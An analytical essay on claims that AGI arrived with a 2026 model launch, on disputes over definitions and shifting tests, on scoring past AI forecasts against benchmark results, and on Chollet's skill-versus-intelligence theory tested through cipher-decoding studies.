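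Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". He had already made this claim in March, when a podcaster asked whether AI could start a technology company and make it worth a billion dollars. Huang said yes, and added that the company would not have to stay that valuable. In the same conversation, he said 100,000 AI agents had zero chance of building Nvidia. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that in September neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition or a test.

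Gary Marcus responded to both. He accused Huang of offering "no evidence and no definitions". His post on Astra, *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, was milder. According to participants in gleem's forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus called his verdict very tentative and gave OpenAI credit on symbolic world models, meaning explicit rules and symbols for how a situation works. He had argued for almost a decade that AI needs them, and he felt vindicated that Astra had built some while solving its most impressive problems. He thought the key question was how robust that ability is. He also complained that OpenAI had given early access to enthusiasts but not sceptics, and he wanted to see Astra attempt ten tasks from a bet he had made in 2024.

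Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not. He may well be right, but he gave no example. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, made a stronger criticism, based on OpenAI's own definition. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) notes that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark for paid work. Brockman therefore announced AGI without the evidence most relevant to his company's definition, though the omission does not mean that Astra did badly on the benchmark.

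### Moving the goalposts

People who think AGI is here, or close, often accuse critics of inventing a new test whenever AI passes the old one. The accusation has some historical basis. Musser writes that the field used to revise its distinction between people and machines after each advance, from chess to chatbots.

*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, says that Marcus helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, then shifted the debate to the ten tasks in his bet. But Marcus and Miles Brundage had published the tasks in December 2024, ten months before the definition came out, so Marcus was holding Astra to a test he had set almost two years earlier.

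Forrester is right that the test is very hard. Marcus and Brundage said that success on at least eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Gleem's thread describes four of the tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, such as following the plot of a new film, and two as expert work, such as writing a legal brief without inventing cases. The other four, which are at the limit of what the most proficient people can do, seem to be writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and turning any mathematical proof into a form a computer can check. An AI would need to do at least two of those four to reach eight, and very few people could do that. Passing would be impressive evidence of AGI, but an AI could fail and still be as capable as most people.

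Marcus also said that, as far as he knew, no AI had managed any of the ten. Evidence about the last one came within days. According to AGI Society, OpenAI reported that a stronger internal model had produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, and that Astra had then formalised and verified it. The bet requires "arbitrary" proofs and this was only one, but it is the same kind of work.

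Companies have also changed their standards for AGI. In March 2023 a team at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, described GPT-4 as an early and incomplete version of AGI. Altman called the same model "still flawed, still limited". The AGI terms in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft changed several times. At first, OpenAI's board could declare AGI, which would end Microsoft's rights to later technology. In 2023, according to press reports that Kahn cites, the companies added a definition based on at least $100 billion in profits. From October 2025 an independent panel of experts had to confirm any declaration. In April 2026 the companies replaced the terms triggered by AGI with fixed dates, as Huxiu's essay recounts.

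After April, OpenAI no longer had to win a board vote, reach a profit figure or satisfy a panel before using the word "AGI", and its president used it five months later. The old profit clause was a strange test, though. It set a very high bar for a company that was losing money, but as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, the iPhone earns billions without being intelligent. Companies may also have good commercial reasons to prefer a date to an argument about the nature of intelligence.

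Forrester argues for writing the criteria down in advance, as it did in August 2025, and then sticking to them. That is good practice, but Forrester set a low standard. To reach its first stage, "competent AGI", a system only has to work within a specific domain under close supervision, which leaves out most of what "general" means. Even so, Forrester thinks Astra barely meets two of its three criteria.

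People who measure different things can go on disagreeing however capable AI becomes, so Huxiu's essay is weak in arguing that the dispute would have ended if AI had really reached human level. Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to assess the claim that AI systems were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many tasks. Of the five families of definitions applied, only the one based on task performance supported the claim. The scores behind this result are one person's judgement, but the paper also suggests sensible questions to ask about any definition: who wrote it, who profits from the answer, who checks the result, and who can change the rules.

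Changing a test can be reasonable. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as intelligent if a judge could not tell it from a person in a written conversation. In the 1960s the chatbot Eliza fooled some people with stock replies, and in 2014 the program Eugene Goostman passed a live competition while lacking most human mental skills. Researchers had good reason to stop relying on the test, because programs had done well on it without the intelligence it was supposed to measure.

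A critic who replaces a test should keep the definition the same, explain what the old test missed, and admit what passing it showed. Ordinary people should also be able to pass the new test. ARC Prize has done well by these standards. When it launched its third test, it said that a top score would not prove AGI. It checked that people could solve every game, and it later admitted that its prediction about efficiency had not held up. Its fourth test will be harder to defend. Bauschard reports that it will focus on invention, and many capable adults rarely invent anything striking. If ordinary people cannot pass it, ARC Prize will have moved from the ability to acquire "any skill a human can" to something much rarer.

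A company that wants to adopt a looser definition should likewise publish it before launching the product that supposedly meets it, and should keep reporting results on the old one. OpenAI could have kept reporting on the old definition in September by releasing Astra's GDPval score with Brockman's announcement, whatever the score was.

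## Checking dated forecasts against results

Anyone can check a forecast that has a date and a number, even if people never agree on what AGI means. Forecasters made many of these between 2022 and 2026, mostly about benchmark scores. Those who answered just before ChatGPT appeared expected far too little progress. A group of AI enthusiasts who answered around the start of 2025 were about right on average. *AI 2027* described faster progress, and most but not all of it has happened so far. Some other predictions of fast progress failed outright.

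### How to score a forecast

To score a forecast, one needs the value when the forecaster made it, the value the forecaster predicted, and the value on the deadline. The pace ratio is the progress that happened divided by the progress forecast:

pace ratio = (result − starting value) ÷ (forecast − starting value)

AI Digest, a publication about AI trends, asked people to predict what the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming problems, would be at the end of 2025. The best score at the time of the survey was 55.0%. The median forecast was 88%, and the result was 80.9%. The score rose by 25.9 percentage points, which was 78% of the 33-point rise forecasters had expected.

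That ratio depends heavily on the starting value. While the survey was still open, OpenAI announced o3, which scored 71.7%. Measured from that score, the rise was 9.2 points against an expected 16.3, which lowers the ratio to 0.56. The lower ratio is fairer only to people who answered after the announcement. The organisers didn't update the survey's reference figures until several weeks after it opened, so some people who answered late still worked from 55%.

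Another problem is that percentage scores can't go above 100, so progress looks slow near the top even if the models are improving as fast as ever. For quantities that grow by doubling, counting doublings makes more sense than counting points. Yes-or-no events have no ratio to work out, so one looks at the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A single low probability proves little, since things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten.

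### Forecasts from just before ChatGPT

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 is the best record of what careful people expected at that time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on the 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025.

Three of the AI questions were about scores on benchmarks: MATH (competition problems for school pupils), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). Another was about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

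| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes were not independent, because the same improvements in language models raised all the scores, so they are better counted as one big surprise than as four. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. Even as a single surprise, the result goes against the critics' claim, because the scores rose more than the forecasters expected.

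The Forecasting Research Institute found that the participants expected too much from green technology, so they were not simply too cautious about technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.

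Individual participants also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still no better than extending the trend. The comparison covers all 38 questions, many of them about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so it doesn't show that AI progress was easy to predict. Assuming no change worked well across the whole set but would have been very inaccurate on the AI benchmarks.

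The institute had also hoped to learn whose long-range views deserve the most trust, but it found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-range questions and their beliefs about long-term risks. Correctly predicting high scores on MATH doesn't give someone much authority about the 2040s.

### What AI researchers predicted in 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The respondents, who put full automation of labour at 2116, also estimated when AI would be able to do 39 specific tasks, with about 250 people answering on each. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to.

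Respondents gave most of the tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. They expected these six to take longer:

| Task | Years from 2023 to an even chance | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world | 12 | 2035 |
| Replicate a good machine-learning paper | 12 | 2035 |
| Install the wiring in a new house | 17 | 2040 |
| Research and write a good machine-learning paper | 19 | 2042 |
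| Prove theorems that top journals would publish | 22 | 2045 |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 27 | 2050 |

An internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, about 24 years before the last of these dates. This is one of the Millennium Prize problems that the survey gave as examples. The task's full wording, given by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in the 2025 journal version of the paper, requires AI to solve a problem from a list "without more input from humans", so whether the proof counts depends on how much OpenAI's researchers guided the work. One proof isn't enough for the theorem task, which requires AI to prove publishable results "routinely and autonomously" and to come up with the theorems itself.

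The definition of "feasible" makes early successes look even earlier, because a task that a laboratory completes in September 2026 may have been feasible a year before. It also makes failures hard to establish. If nobody has got AI to do something, a forecaster can always say that a laboratory could have done it by trying.

AI Impacts, which ran the survey, lists three tasks that respondents thought AI could probably do by 2028: build a website that takes payments, write a song that sounds like a particular artist's, and download and fine-tune a language model. The website prediction looks safe, because by February 2026 AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that turns code into something a computer can run), which would take a person weeks or months.

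Researchers also misjudged the order in which abilities would come. Of the tasks they expected within ten years, the last was finding and patching a security flaw in widely used open-source software, after folding laundry, assembling LEGO, and having a two-legged robot outrun the best human runners over five kilometres. In 2026 models were already finding security flaws in large numbers.

Critics can also point out that for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with their 2016 survey, the expected date had moved later by 2023. This suggests that AI researchers had been too optimistic in 2016. But part of the shift may have occurred because the questionnaire kept tasks that AI had arguably already done, and respondents could only give future dates. For example, the questionnaire still included winning the World Series of Poker, which Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists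 as achieved in 2019, the year researchers had expected. Some forecasts also moved earlier. In 2016, researchers expected AI to write a bestselling novel in 2046, but by 2023 they expected it around 2030.

In his June 2023 essay *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, used trends in computing power, data and model performance to estimate what a large language model would be able to do in 2030. He expected it to be superhuman at some tasks, including programming, hacking and mathematics. He also thought its developer could run enough copies to do 1.8 million years of human work, with a plausible range from 400,000 to 10 million. Nobody can fully score these forecasts before 2030, and "superhuman at mathematics" can mean several things, but on the most natural reading, 2030 now looks too late for the mathematics forecast.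 Steinhardt's trend-based forecast came much closer than those of the researchers who answered the survey a few months later.

### Five benchmarks in 2025

AI Digest surveyed 421 forecasters, recruited mostly through social media and its newsletter. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, most had some experience in AI but not much. Half of the forecasters expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Such a group would be more likely than most to be too optimistic about benchmarks.

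The survey covered SWE-bench Verified and four other benchmarks. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a strong human solution gets 1. Cybench uses problems from professional hacking competitions, OSWorld tests simple office tasks on a computer, and FrontierMath has very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. The ratios in the table come from the starting values, forecasts and results that Epoch AI published.

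| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result | Pace ratio | Ratio from o3's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 | – |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 | – |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.02 | 1.04 |

The middle ratio is 1.06 whichever start one uses. Progress therefore roughly matched the expectations of a group that expected a lot.

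Forecasters underestimated scores on Cybench for two reasons, judging by the explanations some of them gave. Some thought the benchmark sounded hard and didn't look at the trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts unwelcome attention. They had better reasons for overestimating scores on SWE-bench Verified. Reasoning models suit that kind of problem, companies worked hard to improve their scores on it, and scores often rise quickly once they start to climb. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were all broadly right and still isn't sure why the score stopped at 81%.

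The forecast for FrontierMath was less accurate than it looks, because errors in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. The median forecast was about 30% below the final result among people who answered before o3, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The ratio also mixes two sources, since OpenAI measured o3's 24% and Epoch AI measured the final score. Epoch AI's best result for o3 was 18.7%.

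The OSWorld ratio is even less reliable. A July 2025 update changed most of the benchmark's tasks, and a tenth of them depend on live websites, so the scores at the start and end of the year aren't really from the same test. Epoch AI first used 66.3% as the result, which would give a ratio of 1.18.

Some forecasters also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The result fell within these ranges about 81% of the time on average, with a low of 70% for Cybench and a high of 87% for SWE-bench Verified, so this group was realistic about its uncertainty. People who expected human-level machines after 2030 did slightly better on the benchmarks than people who expected them sooner, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Someone who doubts that benchmarks measure the right things can expect rapid progress on them and still think human-level AI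 is far off.

The same people estimated how likely OpenAI was to raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act without supervision, and 30% for help with biological and similar weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. Such forecasts are often scored by squaring the gap between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened. The average penalty here is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Most of it comes from weapons, where forecasters had doubted that models would be much help to people without expertise.

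### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is easier to check than most scenarios because it includes dated numbers. A follow-up by the same team, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), estimates that progress on these measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace.

They then used the ratio to lengthen the scenario's timeline. The scenario began in April 2025, and its takeoff, in which AI research speeds up enormously, began 21 months later, at the start of 2027. Dividing 21 by 0.65 gives about 32 months, which moves the takeoff to late 2027. They moved it further, to mid-2028, because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in the meantime.

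The 65% is an average of very different results. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecasters had predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score then was 74.5%, so progress was only 0.19 times what they predicted. The length of programming task that AI models could complete grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown on the graph they originally published, which contained an error. Averaging across categories of prediction gave between 58% and 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The forecasters preferred the lower figures because seven of the fifteen individual predictions were about computing power, which they consider a less direct sign of what AI can do.

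The scenario depends most on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up AI research. A post on Second Thoughts argued that uplift matters far more than benchmark scores and was only 17% of what the group had predicted. Kokotajlo replied that uplift had risen about as fast as expected, but had started from a lower level than the group believed in April 2025.

For example, suppose forecasters think AI makes researchers 1.2 times as fast and expect that to reach 1.5 in a year. A year later, they learn that the true figure was 1.0 at the start and is 1.25 now. Measured from their original estimate of 1.2, the figure has risen by 0.05 of an expected 0.3, a ratio of 0.17. Measured from the corrected 1.0, it has risen by 0.25, a ratio of 0.83. Kokotajlo's defence is therefore sound as far as the pace of progress goes. But the critics still have a point, because the people forecasting an intelligence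 explosion had overestimated how useful AI already was to researchers, as well as misjudging the future.

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the overall pace at 70 to 90%. The group had changed what it counted since February, so comparing the two percentages does not clearly show an acceleration. It removed old predictions, which is reasonable once their dates have passed. But these included the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025, so the bad miss on SWE-bench Verified no longer counted. The group also left out the largest Chinese company's computing power, for lack of data.

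The percentage leaves out other predictions in the scenario. The forecasters described China's government merging its AI projects and making computing power a priority by mid-2026, and they now think this has not happened. They predicted that the leading American company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but found the real lead was more like zero to two months. They expected security good enough to keep out major criminal hackers, and doubt that Anthropic or OpenAI has it. They were more accurate in predicting that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable, that the best would cost hundreds of dollars a month, and that programmers would adopt them first.

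The forecasters also graded their own predictions. They published their estimates in a spreadsheet and were often hard on themselves, but an outsider might have chosen other measures. The most important part of the scenario is still untested. A reader of *Second Thoughts* objected that *AI 2027* is two stories, one of fairly ordinary progress until early 2027 and another of a sudden leap. Getting the ordinary part roughly right doesn't make the leap much more likely. Lifland thinks careful people can find evidence about the leap before it happens, but he admits that there may be no conclusive evidence.

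A ratio below 1 is also weaker evidence of slower-than-expected progress here than it would be for an ordinary forecast. One of the scenario's authors, commenting on *My AI Predictions for 2027*, said the scenario was roughly his 80th percentile for speed, meaning he had seen about a one-in-five chance of faster progress. Progress at 80% of the scenario's pace may therefore be close to what he expected.

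### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra came third in AI Digest's survey, even though she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark. She published new forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, on 14 January 2026, and one of them no longer held about a month later.

Cotra forecast the time horizon that AI would reach on programming tasks by the end of the year. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a human expert 4 hours 49 minutes. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She suspected that progress had sped up, so she chose 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than 15 and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40.

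In February METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. This was half of Cotra's figure of 24 hours, but time horizons grow by doubling. Going from 4 hours 49 minutes to 24 hours takes about 2.3 doublings, and AI had completed about 1.3 of them within a month or so. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra wrote that her forecast already felt "much too conservative" and that she now expected more than 100 hours by December.

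METR's measurement was very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end would mean almost no progress since January, and the high end would mean the new model had already far exceeded Cotra's December figure. The results on individual tasks were more persuasive. Of METR's 19 tasks that take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

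Cotra's other main forecast was that the best score on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks would rise from 154 to 169 during the year. The AI Futures Project put it at 161 in August. Steady progress would have taken it to about 163 by then, so it was rising at roughly three-quarters of the forecast pace. She was much too cautious about programming but slightly too optimistic about benchmarks in general, at least before GPT-6 Astra came out in September.

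Cotra also listed five things AI would probably be able to do by the end of 2026 and five it probably wouldn't. The first list included organising a child's birthday party for about 20 guests and solving the hardest problem at that year's mathematical olympiad. The second included organising a wedding for 100 and writing, from scratch, a mathematics paper good enough for a top journal. After the Navier–Stokes result, the forecast about the mathematics paper looks wrong, unless "from scratch" rules out a problem that people had already posed. One mistake would be consistent with her expectation of getting about four out of five right on each list.

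### Fast predictions that failed

The best-known failed forecast is probably Dario Amodei's. In March 2025 he said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. Six months later this was plainly untrue of the software industry. In October 2025 Amodei said the 90% figure was true within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with, but he had not limited his March prediction to them. By late 2026 AI did write most of the code at the leading AI companies. His prediction was far too early for the industry, but much closer for a few companies that were unusually keen to use AI.

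Even if Amodei had been right, the share of code AI writes would be a weak measure of how close it is to replacing programmers. He said in the same conversation that people would still need to decide what a program should do. A programmer can have AI write nearly all the code and still spend the day on specifications and checking.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a larger set of predictions of fast progress in his essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of them. It rates three as on track, one as wrong, and four as still open or dated too far ahead to judge. Investment had grown even faster than Aschenbrenner expected, and computing power and algorithms had improved at about the rate he predicted. The prediction graded wrong was that freely downloadable models would fall behind the best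 private ones. In mid-2026 the leading Chinese models were only about three to six months behind. A reader objected that this gap was still large. The scorecard's author agreed that private companies arguably had a lasting advantage, but kept the verdict because the open models had clearly not faded.

The "on track" verdict on Aschenbrenner's prediction that models would outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026 is generous, because it rests mostly on benchmarks, including a score of about 83% on OpenAI's test of paid work. A critic who thinks benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do at work would not accept that evidence. The grader also notes that AI companies' revenue was behind Aschenbrenner's projection and that the "shocking" leap in how capable AI feels had not arrived as he described it.

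Analysts who work with the data every day have also been too optimistic. In May 2025, an Epoch AI analyst predicted that FrontierMath scores would clearly pass 50% by the end of the year, and considered even 75% reasonable. The result was 40.7%. He had reasoned that about three-quarters of the problems were at graduate level or below, so a model that could handle graduate mathematics should solve most of them. But the official difficulty levels turned out to be a poor guide to what models can solve, and he thinks he also read too much into o3's sudden jump.

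In a 2021 scenario about the years up to 2026, Kokotajlo described propaganda written by AI. He has since acknowledged that it hasn't been as effective as he feared. That forecast, like his group's predictions about China and public concern, was partly about how people would react to AI.

### Whose forecasts get into the record

Some forecasters in these surveys volunteered and others were invited by researchers, but neither group is typical. AI Digest mostly reached people who already followed AI closely. Grace and colleagues tried harder to avoid a skewed sample by paying $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes and describing its topic only as the future of AI progress. Even so, the share of people working in industry was only 61% as large among respondents as among non-respondents, and highly cited researchers answered less often than others. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought a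 great deal about when human-level AI would arrive, so it is unlikely that enthusiasts dominated the survey, but most respondents were also not experts on that question.

The AI researchers' answers also depended on how the question was worded. Half the respondents gave the year by which a milestone would have a certain chance of arriving, and the other half gave the chance that it would arrive by a certain year. For machines that outperform people at every task, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34. No later result can show whether AI researchers in general were right, because the same people might have given a date twice as far away if the question had been worded differently.

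The choice of questions favours what is easy to count. Only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025, and the next batch won't resolve until 2030. AI Digest could no longer use a question about persuasion because OpenAI removed that category from its ratings. Benchmark questions can almost always be resolved, so they make up much of the record, but benchmarks mostly consist of tidy tasks with clear feedback. The forecasts therefore test the critics' claim about the pace of progress much better than their claim that important abilities are still missing.

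Sceptics seldom publish forecasts as specific as those in *AI 2027*, which makes their record harder to grade. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a sceptic's post from 2025, is an exception. It predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would not outperform most programmers or AI researchers, substantially speed up software projects, or produce important scientific breakthroughs except by accident. It also predicted that AI would still make mistakes that no five-year-old would make. An *AI 2027* author who commented on the post thought most of these predictions, including the one about breakthroughs, were more likely right than wrong. If solving the Navier–Stokes problem counts as a breakthrough, both writers were too cautious on that point.

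## Chollet's case that language models lack general intelligence

Most forecasts that can be scored are about benchmarks, and Chollet thinks benchmark scores are the wrong thing to look at. He argues that a system can do well at any number of tasks without being intelligent, if its developers prepared it for them. Experiments on models from 2023 and 2024 support much of what he said about their dependence on familiar material, but not his stronger claim that familiarity is all that matters. AI models solved historical ciphers in autumn 2026, which is strong evidence against that claim.

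### Why skill is not intelligence

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) set out the theory three years before ChatGPT. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and can probably learn other things too. The same inference fails for a chess program, because its programmers may have built their own understanding of chess into it, or it may have practised on far more games than a person could play. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, developers can make a program as skilled as they like at one task, and it may still be useless at another.

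Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In his 2024 keynote, he compared skill to a road network and intelligence to a road-building company. The network connects only the places its builders planned for, while the company can connect new ones as needed.

This also gives Chollet a reply to people who accuse critics of moving the goalposts. When a computer masters chess and critics say that it isn't thinking, he agrees with the critics. In his view, the intelligence was in the researchers who wrote the program, and the program is its product.

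His formula has a simplified version for a single task:

score = value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

A system's intelligence is its average score over a chosen range of tasks. The terms mean the following:

- **Value** is how much the tester cares about the task. A test of human-like intelligence gives no value to tasks that don't matter to people.
- **Skill** is how well the system performs once training is over, including in situations it did not meet in training.
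- **Generalisation difficulty** runs from 0 to 1. It is the share of a good solution that is missing from both the system's starting knowledge and the simplest program that would have done perfectly in training. If that simple program keeps working after training, the difficulty is 0.
- **Priors** also run from 0 to 1, and are the share of the solution that the system had before training began.
- **Experience** is the relevant information that training offers and the system has not yet absorbed, added up step by step. Repetition costs nothing to a learner who has already understood, but a slow learner pays for every repeat.

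Suppose Ana and Ben learn a card game that neither has seen before, and become equally good at it. The game's value and their skill are both 1. Each already knows a fifth of the solution from other card games, so their priors are 0.2. The generalisation difficulty is 0.6. Each game they play offers information worth 0.04. Ana needs 10 games and Ben needs 70.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | 10 × 0.04 = 0.4 | 70 × 0.04 = 2.8 |
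| Priors + experience | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Score | 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = 1.0 | 0.6 ÷ 3.0 = 0.2 |

They would get the same mark in an exam at the end, but on Chollet's measure Ana showed five times as much intelligence. A program written to play this game perfectly would score zero on that measure, because it would start with the whole solution and have nothing to generalise.

When a language model is given a new task, everything it learned in pretraining counts as priors. The formula lowers the model's score for what it already knew about that task but barely penalises irrelevant knowledge, so training on much of the internet has little effect on the score by itself.

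Nobody can calculate these scores exactly for a real system. Chollet measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces a given result, and no general method exists for finding that length. He presents the formula as a guide for designing tests and says it is not the "one true" definition of intelligence.

Others doubt that Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning is broad enough. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. Aguilera Briones warns that in practice the definition may be tied so closely to one kind of abstract puzzle that it measures skill at those puzzles instead of intelligence.

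Even supporters of Chollet's theory can misapply it. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on his puzzle tests, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand, and took this as support for his theory. But the survey measured efficiency by cost, while Chollet's formula counts only information. He mentions computing, time and energy as factors other researchers might add.

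The definition also allows for a system that is human-level in the everyday sense but not in Chollet's. With enough preparation, a model might do nearly everything a person can do while learning new things slowly. Chollet replies that such a system would not stay human-level for long, because the world keeps changing and developers can never train a model on everything it will encounter.

### Familiar and unfamiliar ciphers

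In the keynote Chollet made this theory testable. He said a language model's performance depends "purely on task familiarity" and not on the task's complexity. On this view, a model stores a huge number of templates for solving problems, and it answers a question by finding the template that fits and filling in the new details. It should therefore solve complex problems easily when it has a familiar template, but fail at even simple problems when it doesn't.

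He traced this to how the models work. Training a neural network resembles drawing a curve through a set of points, and the curve is reliable only near those points. To handle problems unlike the training data, he thought, AI needed to search through possible programs, combining simple operations until some combination fitted the examples. That takes very little data, but the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable, so he wanted to use neural networks to guide the search.

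A good test of the hypothesis needs tasks that differ in familiarity but not much in complexity. Caesar ciphers, one of Chollet's examples, nearly meet this requirement. They replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so a shift of three turns "a" into "d". The method is the same for every shift, but some shifts are much more common online. Internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, and tutorials often use a shift of three.

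*Embers of Autoregression* (2023), a study Chollet cited in the keynote, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were both significantly better at decoding a shift of 13 than a shift of two. Complexity can't explain this, since a shift of two requires less counting. In the keynote, Chollet wrongly said that models could manage shifts of three and five but would fail at 13. When he made the same argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, he used a shift of nine as his example of a failure, which fits the evidence much better.

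Familiarity clearly affected these models' performance, but so did other factors. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) tested models on ciphers, having them write out their steps, and treated ciphers that needed more steps as more complex. It found both memorisation and "noisy reasoning", meaning real step-by-step work that is prone to errors. If that is right, "not at all" was too strong even for the models of the time.

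McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested an early version of o1, which OpenAI released a month after the keynote. On ordinary examples, o1 did about as well on ciphers with a shift of 12, which is rare, as on those with a shift of 13. The gap reappeared when the hidden message was an unlikely string of words. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 92% for the most likely messages to 47% for the least likely. Reasoning had greatly reduced the effect of familiarity but had not removed it.

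Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, ran a more detailed test on GPT-4o, which was not a reasoning model. They gave it the shift and did not let it use tools. The table shows how often its answer was exactly right.

| Shift | Decoding English | Decoding nonsense words | Encoding English | Encoding nonsense words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 28% | 64% | 4% |
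| 6 | 80% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 9 | 68% | 32% | 0% | 4% |

Giving GPT-4o 50 worked examples did little to improve these very poor results. But when Musawi and Lu asked it to write a program for the task, the program gave the right answer every time, whatever the shift. They suggest that GPT-4o had simply memorised the code, but that code contains the general method, which Chollet said models lacked. GPT-4o's difficulty was in carrying out the method letter by letter.

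Early reasoning models also struggled. In its reasoning, QwQ-32B repeatedly flagged its decoded text as possibly wrong because the words were nonsense. DeepSeek-R1 failed in all five attempts to encode two nonsense words, though each answer was close. *CipherBank* (2025), a benchmark of decryption problems, found that every model tested made many errors on the Vigenère cipher, which changes the shift from letter to letter.

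By autumn 2026, general-purpose models were breaking ciphers that had gone unsolved for centuries. *The Straits Times' ‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, describes how the engineer Carter Church used GPT-6 Astra to read a coded 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. Decoding its two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters took six hours, and Church needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking or the period. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, helped verify the solution and said that people using AI had cracked most of the ciphers on his list since mid-September.

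This was much harder than the Caesar tests, in which researchers gave the model the method and the key. Church gave Astra one blurry scan from a 1969 army journal. According to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026), Astra transcribed the marks and broke the code, two jobs that usually take different specialists. No full solution existed for it to memorise.

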